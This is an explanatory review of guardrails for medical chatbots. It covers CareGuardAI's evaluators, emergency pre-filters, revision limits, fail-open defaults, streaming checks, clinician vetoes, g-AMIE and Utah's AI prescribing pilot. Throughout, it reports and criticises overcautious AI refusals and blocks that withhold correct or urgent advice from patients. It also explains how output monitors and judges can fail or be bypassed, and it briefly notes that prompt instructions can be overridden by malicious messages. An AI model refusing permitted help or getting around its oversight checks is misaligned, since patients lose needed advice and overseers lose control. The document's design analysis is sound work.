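A controller, which combines a small language model with keyword rules, first assigns the question to one of six risk categories and checks for anything that makes the patient vulnerable, in this case pregnancy. If an important fact is missing, such as the severity of her symptoms, the controller can ask her a multiple-choice question. Fixed rules then turn the results into instructions for GPT-4o-mini, including one not to prescribe. GPT-4o-mini's draft says that aspirin has some uses in pregnancy but also carries risks, and refers her to her obstetrician or midwife.

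Two evaluators, both running a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, score the draft from 1 to 5. One scores clinical risk and looks for faults such as diagnosing, prescribing or endorsing a harmful plan. The other scores hallucination risk by rating factual errors and faulty reasoning separately and taking the higher rating. The patient sees the draft only if both scores are 2 or lower.

If either score is 3 or more, the evaluators' objections go back to GPT-4o-mini, which can revise the draft up to three times. In one test, the researchers planted a draft that gave fixed doses of acetaminophen (paracetamol) and ibuprofen for a child with a fever. The draft scored 4 on both scales. The revision said the right use depends on the child's age and weight and recommended consulting a professional. It scored 2 and 1.

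The paper describes two outcomes for a draft that never passes. In the text, the system blocks it and tells the patient to consult a professional. The printed algorithm instead returns the last revision and routes the case to a fallback. In that algorithm, the evaluators score the first draft and the first two revisions, but not the third and last. A developer who copied it could therefore send patients an unscored draft.

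The aspirin example also shows a drawback of the constraints. Without the controller, GPT-4o-mini told the patient to consult her provider before taking anything. It added that doctors may recommend low-dose aspirin for women at risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, and that higher doses are usually inadvisable. Nasarian and colleagues give this answer a clinical risk score of 4 because they count it as prescribing. The approved answer omits all these details, and it's hard to see how that makes the patient safer.

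### What the pass rates measure

Nasarian and colleagues compare the full system with GPT-4o-mini alone on three sets of test questions. PatientSafeBench and MedSafetyBench contain questions that invite unsafe answers, and MedHallu tests for invented medical facts. The table shows the share of answers that scored 2 or lower on both scales.

| Test set | Questions | GPT-4o-mini alone | CareGuardAI |
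|---|---|---|---|
| PatientSafeBench | 466 | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| MedSafetyBench | 450 | 86.7% | 99.8% |
| MedHallu | 200 | 60% | 99.5% |

The same kind of evaluator both controls which answers are released and grades the results, so a dangerous answer that it misses counts as a success. In a separate test, the hallucination evaluator had an AUROC of 77%, meaning it would score a false answer as riskier than a true one in about 77% of random pairs. Nasarian and colleagues leave validation by clinicians to future work.

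Most of the improvement seems to come from the controller's instructions rather than the release check. On PatientSafeBench, the instructions alone cut safety violations from 19.7% to 2.8% overall, and among requests for prescriptions from 57.7% to 11.3%. In the full system, at most 1.1% of questions in any test set needed a revision, so the experiments provide little evidence about how well the release check would work with a model that often writes dangerous drafts.

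In an ablation, removing the controller lowered the pass rate on MedHallu from 99.5% to 39.0%. This suggests that the controller matters, but the drop may also reflect a lack of revisions, since the version without the controller blocked 61% of answers and revised none. The main results also seem to include too few revisions. On PatientSafeBench, the system reportedly revised one answer (0.2%) and blocked six (1.3%), although it is supposed to block an answer only after three failed revisions.

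The results also favour caution over usefulness, because Nasarian and colleagues count appropriate refusals as a success but don't measure how many patients get a useful answer. They acknowledge that the system may send people with low-risk questions to a doctor unnecessarily. The average delay is 13.8 seconds per question even though the system rarely revises an answer, so a patient whose answer needs three revisions would wait much longer.

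### Scoring the danger, not the subject

A risk scale can also block the right answer to an emergency. *Improving the Safety and Trustworthiness of Medical AI via Multi-Agent Evaluation Loops* (Ghafoor, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar five-level scale and release limit. It defines level 3 as recommendations that require consulting a clinician and level 5 as a response that "addresses an emergency scenario with potentially life threatening consequences". Read literally, this definition gives "call an ambulance now" the highest risk score, so the system would withhold it.

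Their evaluators may not have applied the definition so literally, because the revised answers to emergency questions reportedly included warnings and referrals. But a developer shouldn't rely on an evaluator deviating from its instructions. The scale should measure the harm that could result from following the answer or from missing an urgent step it omits. For a patient with crushing chest pain, "call an ambulance now" would then score 1 and "I can't give medical advice" would score 5.

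### What the patient gets instead

A patient with chest pain who gets a refusal is worse off than one who is told to call emergency services, because she may lose time she needs to survive. Research on mental-health chatbots describes similar harm from blocking. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a 2026 systematic review, cites a study in which guardrails harmed users by ending therapeutic conversations at critical moments. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, a 2025 review, reports that models sometimes broke off conversations about suicide without explanation, which left users feeling abandoned.

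Developers can decide in advance what should replace each kind of blocked answer. This is a better solution than removing the guardrails, which wouldn't help, since 21 of the 27 studies in the 2026 review reported that chatbots failed to detect crises adequately.

| Response to a veto | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The user wants help with wrongdoing and has no medical need | Abandons a patient if the guardrail misread the request |
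| Revise the draft | A useful answer has a fault that the model can fix, such as a missing referral | Takes time and may hide the danger instead of removing it |
| Send a fixed message | Clinicians know the danger in advance and the right advice is nearly always the same | Can seem cold or miss the patient's actual question |
| Pass to a person | The case is serious and the right advice depends on judgement | Works only if someone is available soon enough |

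Revision works best when the broken rule makes the fix clear. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two clinicians helped write four rules for mental-health chatbots. One requires a referral to a licensed professional if the user's problem is at least moderately severe. If a draft breaks only this rule, the model can add the referral and keep the rest.

Fixed messages should differ according to the danger. *ECHO* (Külçe, Esen and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype health assistant that screens patients' questions before the model answers them. If it detects a risk of self-harm, it shows a supportive message and the patient's emergency contacts. For an acute medical problem, it recommends immediate emergency care, and for a harmful treatment, it tells the patient to see a physician. Attempts to manipulate the system and requests unrelated to health get only a brief refusal.

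The wording of the fixed message also matters. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a study of ChatGPT users, one man complained that the chatbot "only told me to visit a doctor". The clinicians interviewed for *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification*, which describes the design of a chatbot for people with depression, considered safety checks non-negotiable but criticized the abrupt switch to crisis resources. A good fixed message therefore acknowledges what the patient said before telling her what to do. The designers of the sexual-health chatbot in *Trust-Centered Design and Feasibility Evaluation of an AI-Enabled Conversational Health Tool* plan to combine supportive language with a referral to a clinician or a suitable service, such as a domestic-violence hotline.

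### Steering to a safe action

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, make the general case against guardrails that can only refuse. If a model is steering a car towards an obstacle and the guardrail merely blocks its next command, the car crashes. They therefore combine a monitor, which predicts danger, with a fallback policy that takes over and steers to safety. In simplified form, the monitor estimates

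$$V(z) = \max_{\pi} \min_{t \ge 0} \ell(s_t).$$

$z$ is the information the system has at the start, and $\ell(s_t)$ is the distance from failure at time $t$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The minimum is the closest the system comes to failure under a policy $\pi$, and the maximum is that distance under the policy that keeps the system furthest from failure. If $V$ is negative, no policy can prevent failure, so the guardrail has to intervene while $V$ is still positive.

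The driving simulation by Pandya and colleagues shows why a guardrail's monitor and fallback policy both matter. A guardrail that could only stop the car had the fewest crashes, because stopping ended the simulation, but the car reached its destination no more often than without a guardrail. Adding a fallback policy made little difference, because the monitor looked only one step ahead and often reacted too late. When the researchers trained the monitor and fallback together, the car reached its destination more often than with any other guardrail they tried.

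In another experiment, the model gave written advice to a simulated driver. The model had been given the correct action, but 46.5% of runs failed when the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, compared with 15.1% for a driver without that trait. A correct fallback message can likewise fail to help a patient if it doesn't convince her to act.

All these tests took place in simulations of driving, shopping and advising a driver. The method also needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions lead to harm, and nobody has one for patients. Medical developers can still borrow the principle of having a safe action ready for every veto and intervening early enough for that action to work, but clinicians have to choose the actions.

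### Emergency rules before the model

A system can recognize some emergencies from the patient's message before the model writes a reply. In *Guardrails First*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Agrawal (2026) describes how the health company Hinge Health does this. Ordinary code runs before the model on every turn. If it finds signs of self-harm or an acute medical emergency, it directs the person to 911, the US emergency number, or 988, the crisis line. The message never reaches the conversational model, so the model can't overrule the decision. Agrawal argues that decisions that must never be wrong shouldn't depend on a model's probabilities or on prompt instructions that a malicious message could override.

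This account comes from one practitioner, includes no data on outcomes, and doesn't explain how the code recognizes an emergency. In ECHO, pattern-matching rules take less than a millisecond and catch explicit signals, such as the name of a medicine close to a word for self-harm. A small trained classifier then checks the messages the rules let through. On 508 test questions in Turkish, the classifier caught 90.6% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 13% of the safe ones. Most of its misses were serious problems the patient had phrased as routine questions.

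Large commercial systems have a similar weakness. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in 2026, tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians. The tool correctly handled classic emergencies such as stroke but underestimated 52% of all emergencies. It told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get checked within 24 to 48 hours. Its crisis messages appeared more often when suicidal patients named no method than when they named one.

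Keyword rules would probably fail in the same way, because people know the words for a stroke but may describe ketoacidosis as feeling sick and thirsty. The rules should therefore be able to escalate a message but never clear it. If no rule matches, the message still goes through the classifier, and the guardrail checks the model's answer for missing emergency advice. Developers should test the rules on emergencies described in patients' own words, including misspellings.

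### How many revisions to allow

Each revision takes time and gives the guardrail another chance to make a mistake. Suppose the guardrail misses 10% of dangerous drafts and the model keeps writing dangerous ones. With a single draft, the chance that one reaches the patient is 10%. With three revisions, there are four drafts, and if the misses are independent, the chance rises to

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%.$$

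Feedback can reduce this risk by helping the model fix the problem, but it can increase the risk if the model only changes the wording that triggered the guardrail.

Ghafoor and colleagues allowed up to five rounds of evaluation for each of 900 questions designed to provoke unsafe answers. Most answers that eventually passed did so by the third round, after two revisions. DeepSeek R1 never produced an acceptable answer to 5.8% of the questions, and Med-PaLM, a medical model from Google, failed on 8.2%. The number that passed in each round is uncertain because the published counts add up to 900, even though some questions never received an acceptable answer. The average delay for answers that passed was 8.5 seconds.

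Two revisions are a sensible limit for ordinary faults. If the danger is severe and clinicians have already prepared a message for it, the system should send that message after the first veto.

### When the check fails or the text is streaming

A guardrail can crash, time out or return something the program can't interpret. The program then has to release the answer unchecked or withhold it. OpenAI's guardrails library continues by default as if the guardrail had found nothing wrong. The documentation calls this "fail-safe" mode, which is misleading for a medical developer because an unchecked answer can reach the patient. A strict mode instead raises an error, which the developer can use to trigger a fixed message.

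For medical advice, withholding the answer is the better default when the guardrail fails. The fixed message shown instead should explain that no checked answer is available, suggest a pharmacist or nurse line, and list the symptoms that need emergency care. The program should store this message locally so that it can still appear when the model's server is down. It should count checks that didn't complete separately from passes, because otherwise a broken guardrail and a perfectly safe model would look the same in the log. Before launch, the developer should switch the guardrail off and confirm that no draft reaches a patient.

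CareGuardAI falls back on keyword scoring when it can't interpret an evaluator's output. This keeps the system running, but keyword scoring may fail to distinguish a warning about ibuprofen from a recommendation to take it. The fallback should therefore be able to block an answer but not release one.

Many chatbots show text while the model is still writing it, so a patient may act on a dangerous sentence before the check has finished. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes this as a choice between speed and safety. By default, OpenAI's library completes every check before it shows any text, but with streaming on, it shows the text immediately. Portkey, which makes software for routing requests to language models, warns that its checks on streamed answers are "informational only" and can't block anything on the server.

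NVIDIA's guardrail software compromises by checking streamed text in chunks. This works for faults visible in a single phrase, such as an insult, but medical advice often depends on the whole answer. One chunk might be "ibuprofen is fine for most people with a sore knee", and the next "but don't take it while you're on warfarin". Checking only the first chunk could block a safe answer, and checking any single chunk can't show that the whole answer lacks a warning. LiteLLM's *OpenAI Moderation* describes a safer method, in which the program collects the whole answer and checks it before releasing or blocking it. The patient can see a progress message in the meantime, and emergency messages from code don't have to wait.

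OpenAI warns that if a program adds a user's message to the conversation history before checking it, the model receives that message on every later turn, even if it was blocked. A medical system should also keep a vetoed draft out of the history, so that the model doesn't build on its own bad advice. But it should keep the patient's message that prompted the draft, because that may be the only place where she mentioned warfarin.

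### Learning from blocked answers

For each answer, the log should contain the question, the relevant parts of the patient's record, every draft with its scores, the criterion that triggered a veto, the message the patient saw and the delay. It should also identify the versions of the model and the guardrail. The system described by Agrawal removes protected health information before data enters general storage, so developers never see that information on their dashboards. But a reviewer can't judge the warfarin answer without the medication list. The developer therefore needs a separate, restricted store for clinical review, with names and other identifying details removed where possible.

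Agrawal recommends human review of every high-stakes case and a random sample of the rest. The sample has to include released answers, because reviewers who see only blocked answers can find false blocks but not missed harms. When a safety score suddenly drops, she advises checking the judge before changing the model. In her example, a judge wrongly flags general caffeine advice for mentioning pregnancy, although the answer never claimed the user was pregnant. Changing the model in response could make good answers worse.

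Once clinicians confirm that a blocked answer was dangerous, developers can use it to improve the model. Jin, Ying and colleagues (2026) show how this might work in *A Human-Centric Pipeline for Aligning Large Language Models with Chinese Medical Ethics*. They trained an evaluator on responses labeled by six students of medicine and ethics. A very large model then generated several answers to each question, the evaluator kept only those that met all its criteria, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate them. After each round, they looked for scenarios where the small model still did badly and generated more questions about them.

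Over five rounds, the share of risky answers fell from 16.2% to 3.2%. The first round alone brought it down to 4.9%, so the return to weak scenarios contributed much less than the initial imitation. Performance slipped in some scenarios during the last two rounds, perhaps because the new data no longer covered them. The questions were synthetic, and the training was supervised fine-tuning (imitation of good answers) rather than reinforcement learning, so the study doesn't show what would happen with answers blocked in a real clinic.

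The same study suggests that some faults need a remedy other than retraining. Five rounds of training raised accuracy on drug-safety questions from 34.7% to only 52.8%, whereas a version of the model that looked up reference material reached 82.4%. If the log shows that a model keeps missing drug interactions, access to an interaction database may help more than retraining on blocked answers.

When retraining makes sense, the developer can add the patient's question to the training prompts, together with a safe answer written by a clinician. The developer should keep the release guardrail's scores out of the reward so that the guardrail remains an independent check. The developer should also keep old scenarios in the training set and reserve some new cases for the test set. If clinicians find that the guardrail wrongly blocked an answer, the developer should correct the guardrail instead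 of retraining the model.

### The warfarin question from start to finish

Suppose a patient types "on coumadin, knee is killing me, advil ok?" The code looks up the brand names and identifies warfarin and ibuprofen. Her message matches no emergency rule, but because she takes a blood thinner, the controller asks whether she has black stools, has vomited blood or has hit her head. She says no to all three. If she had said yes to any of them, the code would have immediately told her to get emergency care, and the model would not have answered.

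The controller instructs the model to take the warfarin into account, but the model still writes a warm reply telling the patient she may take ibuprofen. The program holds back the whole draft while the guardrail checks it against the warfarin criterion. The guardrail vetoes the draft because it permits ibuprofen. If the check had timed out, the program would also have withheld the draft, and the patient would have received the general message for failed checks.

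The danger is severe and well known, so the program doesn't ask for a revision. It selects a message that clinicians have approved for this combination and fills in the brand names that she used. The log records the draft and the veto, and a clinician later confirms that the draft was dangerous and adds the question to the next training set. The patient sees only this:

> I'm sorry your knee hurts so much. Please don't take Advil (ibuprofen) while you're on Coumadin (warfarin), because together they can cause serious bleeding. Rest your knee and try a cold pack. Call your pharmacist today to ask whether acetaminophen (Tylenol) is right for you, and how much is safe with Coumadin. If you've already taken Advil, don't take any more, and call your pharmacist or the clinic that manages your Coumadin now. Get emergency care right away if you have black or bloody stools, vomit blood or hit your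 head.

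## Dividing authority between the guardrail and clinicians

A developer who gives a guardrail a veto still has to decide whether a person can overrule it. In the warfarin example, a clinician saw the blocked draft only afterwards. The developer could instead let her release blocked answers, or hold back every answer of a certain kind until she approves it.

The table applies these arrangements to the earlier invented example, in which a guardrail checks 10,000 answers and blocks 297 acceptable ones and 90 of the 100 dangerous ones.

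| Arrangement | Answers a clinician reads | Dangerous answers that reach patients | Acceptable answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guardrail's decision is final | 0 | 10 | 297 |
| A clinician may release blocked answers | 387 | 10, plus any she releases by mistake | 297, minus those she releases |
| A clinician must approve every answer that the guardrail passes | 9,613 | At most 10 | 297, plus any she rejects by mistake |

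At one minute per answer, a clinician would need about 6.5 hours to read the blocked answers and 160 hours to read all the others. Requiring clinicians to approve answers is therefore practical only for a limited class, such as diagnoses or prescriptions.

### How g-AMIE divides the work

The best-documented division of authority is in g-AMIE, a Google research system for medical consultations by text. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) built it on the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash and describe it in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. Only a physician may give the patient individualised medical advice, which the paper defines as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient.

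A dialogue model first takes the patient's history. It then drafts a list of possible diagnoses, which the patient doesn't see, and asks questions to narrow it down. Finally, it summarises the conversation, invites corrections and explains that a physician will review the case. A separate guardrail agent screens every message before the patient sees it and revises any that contain individualised advice, up to three times per turn. This agent is a prompted judge whose instructions contain the definition of individualised advice and many examples. The researchers tuned these instructions on older dialogues that medical students had labeled.

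After the conversation, another component writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The physician reads both alongside the transcript, edits them as needed, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

This guardrail blocks advice because a machine is giving it, even if the advice is safe. "Don't take ibuprofen with your warfarin" is correct, but the guardrail agent is supposed to remove it and leave the matter to the physician, and the patient may take the ibuprofen in the meantime. Read literally, the definition also covers telling someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance. A developer who copies the design should exempt emergency instructions and urgent warnings.

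### What the g-AMIE study found

Patient actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians followed the same ban on advice and wrote the same kind of notes as g-AMIE. More experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted each consultation, and a third group of physicians rated the results. A language model scored the accuracy of the diagnoses.

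| Measure | g-AMIE | Primary care physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individualised advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Important warning signs covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Patient message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

g-AMIE kept advice out of 54 of its 60 consultations, with a 95% interval from about 80% to 95%. The other six were borderline. In one, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. The raters found no consultation in which it definitely gave advice, though zero in 60 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%. Only one rater judged each consultation, and the boundary is hard to draw: on 1,309 turns from older dialogues, agreement among three raters was 80%.

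The 90% figure applies to the whole system, because the study compared g-AMIE with clinicians and not with a version that lacked the guardrail agent. The dialogue model itself was also instructed to avoid giving advice. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the clinicians, because they had no training in this format and physicians normally give advice as they go.

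Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% of the time that physicians had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study. This figure is only a rough estimate because it comes from comparing two studies. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer.

The physicians' edits did not improve the diagnoses in 93.3% of g-AMIE's scenarios, including 21.7% in which the edits made them worse. The reviewers did consistently correct invented facts in the notes. Mandatory approval made a physician accountable for each decision, but it was a weak way to improve diagnoses. In interviews, the reviewers said they wanted more ways to escalate a case or contact the patient directly. A clinician with authority over an answer needs more options than sending it or asking for another appointment.

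### The argument of "The Clinician's Veto"

In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) consider systems that prescribe without a physician approving each prescription. They argue that liability for errors then tends to fall on clinicians who had no real chance to prevent them, and they set minimum conditions for allowing such systems.

The system must stop and pass the case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a threshold. For this to work, its confidence has to be calibrated, so that about 90% of the decisions it rates as 90% certain are correct. It must also show the clinician why it is uncertain. If several treatments are reasonable, it should show the options. If it has data on too few similar patients, it should show only the clinical data, because clinicians tend to defer even to a baseless recommendation. Finally, it must record the reasoning behind each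 decision so that others can audit it and assign liability. LaRocco and colleagues accept that a system meeting these conditions would hardly be autonomous, and they intend it to be that way.

They surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs, and 67.4% would not permit AI prescribing without calibrated escalation. On a five-point scale of safety relative to a system that never escalates, calibrated escalation scored 3.71 and uncalibrated escalation 2.06. The clinicians considered uncalibrated escalation less safe than no escalation, perhaps because it gives false reassurance. Even for refills of low-risk drugs in uncomplicated patients, only 23.5% supported AI prescribing without a clinician's sign-off, and support was 5% or less for new prescriptions.

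The evidence on liability is weaker. Respondents read four scenarios in which a prescription harmed a patient, and in all of them they held organisations more responsible than individuals. The gap was smallest when the system had reported low confidence and a clinician had then agreed with the escalated prescription. Respondents held that clinician more responsible than one who had agreed with an escalated prescription when the system had reported high confidence. LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more liability when they can see the system's uncertainty. But the difference in responsibility between the two clinicians was only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 5, and respondents were rating a hypothetical clinician, not accepting liability themselves. Most also worked in one university hospital system.

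### H.R. 238 and the Utah pilot

The US bill H.R. 238 is not law, and Utah's pilot began with a physician approving every renewal, though LaRocco and colleagues write that both allow AI to prescribe without clinician oversight.

The U.S. *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238) would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. The bill requires authorisation by both the state and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though LaRocco and colleagues describe either one as sufficient. Its sponsor introduced it in January 2025, and in July 2026 PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed it in a House committee.

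Utah suspended enforcement of certain rules so that the company Doctronic could use AI to renew existing prescriptions. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), excludes new prescriptions, changes of treatment and controlled substances. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reach the pharmacy, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. They then check 5–10% of renewals each month. A patient can request a physician at any point, and a pharmacist can refer any renewal to one.

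In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in a letter that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the fact, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed. The state refused in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), on the grounds that a physician was still approving every renewal. The official status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy), also places the pilot in this first phase of physician approval, about three months after launch, and reports no serious safety incidents.

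The contract took effect in October 2025 for 12 months and could be extended once by up to 12 more, so the pilot needed the extension to continue beyond October 2026. *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (HealthDay, November 2026) reports that the state kept the program but removed two drugs from its list. Utah has also let another company, Nolla Health, issue first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels. In Nolla's program, physicians approve prescriptions in advance for only the first 100 patients, but the licensing board chose the physician who oversees the reviews.

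TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that after five months, Doctronic's AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. The physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the escalations overcautious.

Per 1,000 requests, that is about 65 renewals that a physician would not have approved without more information. If the rate stayed the same in the final phase, a 10% sample would include six or seven of them, reviewed only after the AI had issued the prescriptions. Few of the 65 may be dangerous, since the state's status page rates the disagreements reported by then as minor-to-moderate risk at most, but patients' protection still depends heavily on the phase.

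### Routine approval and binding errors

An agreement rate of 91% may mean that the AI is usually right, or that the physicians have become used to agreeing. The same habit can weaken a guardrail's veto. In the invented example, a clinician who released every blocked answer would be right 77% of the time. If clinicians release 10% of the 90 dangerous answers that were blocked, the number of dangerous answers reaching patients rises from 10 to 19. If habit leads them to release half, the number rises to 55.

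A final veto avoids this, but it applies its designers' mistakes to every patient. One of Geng and colleagues' draft criteria penalized a model for admitting to being an AI. As a final veto, it would have blocked honest answers until someone rewrote it. A final veto also can't account for facts missing from the record, such as a specialist's approval of an unusual drug combination.

The better choice depends on what the patient loses when the guardrail wrongly blocks an answer. For warfarin and ibuprofen, the prepared message gives sound advice, so the veto can be final while the patient is waiting. Where the right advice depends on the individual case, a clinician should be able to release a blocked answer. The clinician needs to see the patient's record and the reason for the block, and should write down why they disagree. Their decision should apply only to that answer. For the few harms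 with no legitimate exception, such as a lethal dose, the developer can prohibit overrides.

To check whether clinicians are still reading carefully, the developer can add drafts known to be dangerous to the review queue and count how many the clinicians release. These drafts must never reach a patient, even if a reviewer releases them. If clinicians keep releasing answers that one criterion blocks, and a second reviewer agrees with them, the criterion needs changing.

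### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes AI-based medical devices as high-risk if they need an independent body's assessment. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can recognise automation bias and can disregard, override or reverse an output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 doesn't specify whether a guardrail's block counts as an output. If it does, a veto that no clinician can reverse may be hard to justify, although the article also ties oversight measures to the risk and the context of use.

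US federal law has no equivalent general duty. Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device if the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that gives patients treatment advice doesn't qualify for the exemption. LaRocco and colleagues report that the FDA had cleared no autonomous prescribing service. Federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah. The physician reviews there are therefore mainly a contractual duty.

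### Who may change the criteria

Changing the criteria needs stricter control than overriding a single decision, because it affects every later patient rather than just one. When LaRocco and colleagues asked who should set the confidence threshold for escalation, 59.5% of respondents chose regulators, independent clinical boards or bodies representing several groups. Only 5.3% chose AI companies.

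The director of Utah's AI office can amend Doctronic's safety protocol in writing after consulting the licensing division. But the protocol also provides for "regular updates" to safety parameters, and it is unclear which of these count as amendments. Michelle Mello, a Stanford researcher whom TechTarget cites, warns that vendors may make significant changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. Section 515C of the same US act partly addresses this problem for medical devices by letting the FDA approve a plan for specified future changes, which the manufacturer can then make without a new application.

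A developer can test a proposed change to a criterion by running the old and new versions on the same logged answers. If 150 of 10,000 verdicts change, physicians can read those 150 instead of the whole log. The developer should also test the new version on the fixed set of known dangerous answers, then run it temporarily alongside the old one without the power to block anything.

Someone other than the author of a change to the guardrail should approve it. The record should contain the old and new wording, the reason, the test results, the approver and the date. The developer should keep the previous version ready to restore. Publishing the reasons helps outsiders challenge them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), for example, examines whether the Doctronic pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record.

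The guardrail applies a new criterion when releasing answers as soon as the developer installs it, but the model's weights still reflect the old one. If clinicians relax a veto that was too broad, the guardrail will stop blocking good answers, but the model may keep avoiding the subject until the developer retrains it.
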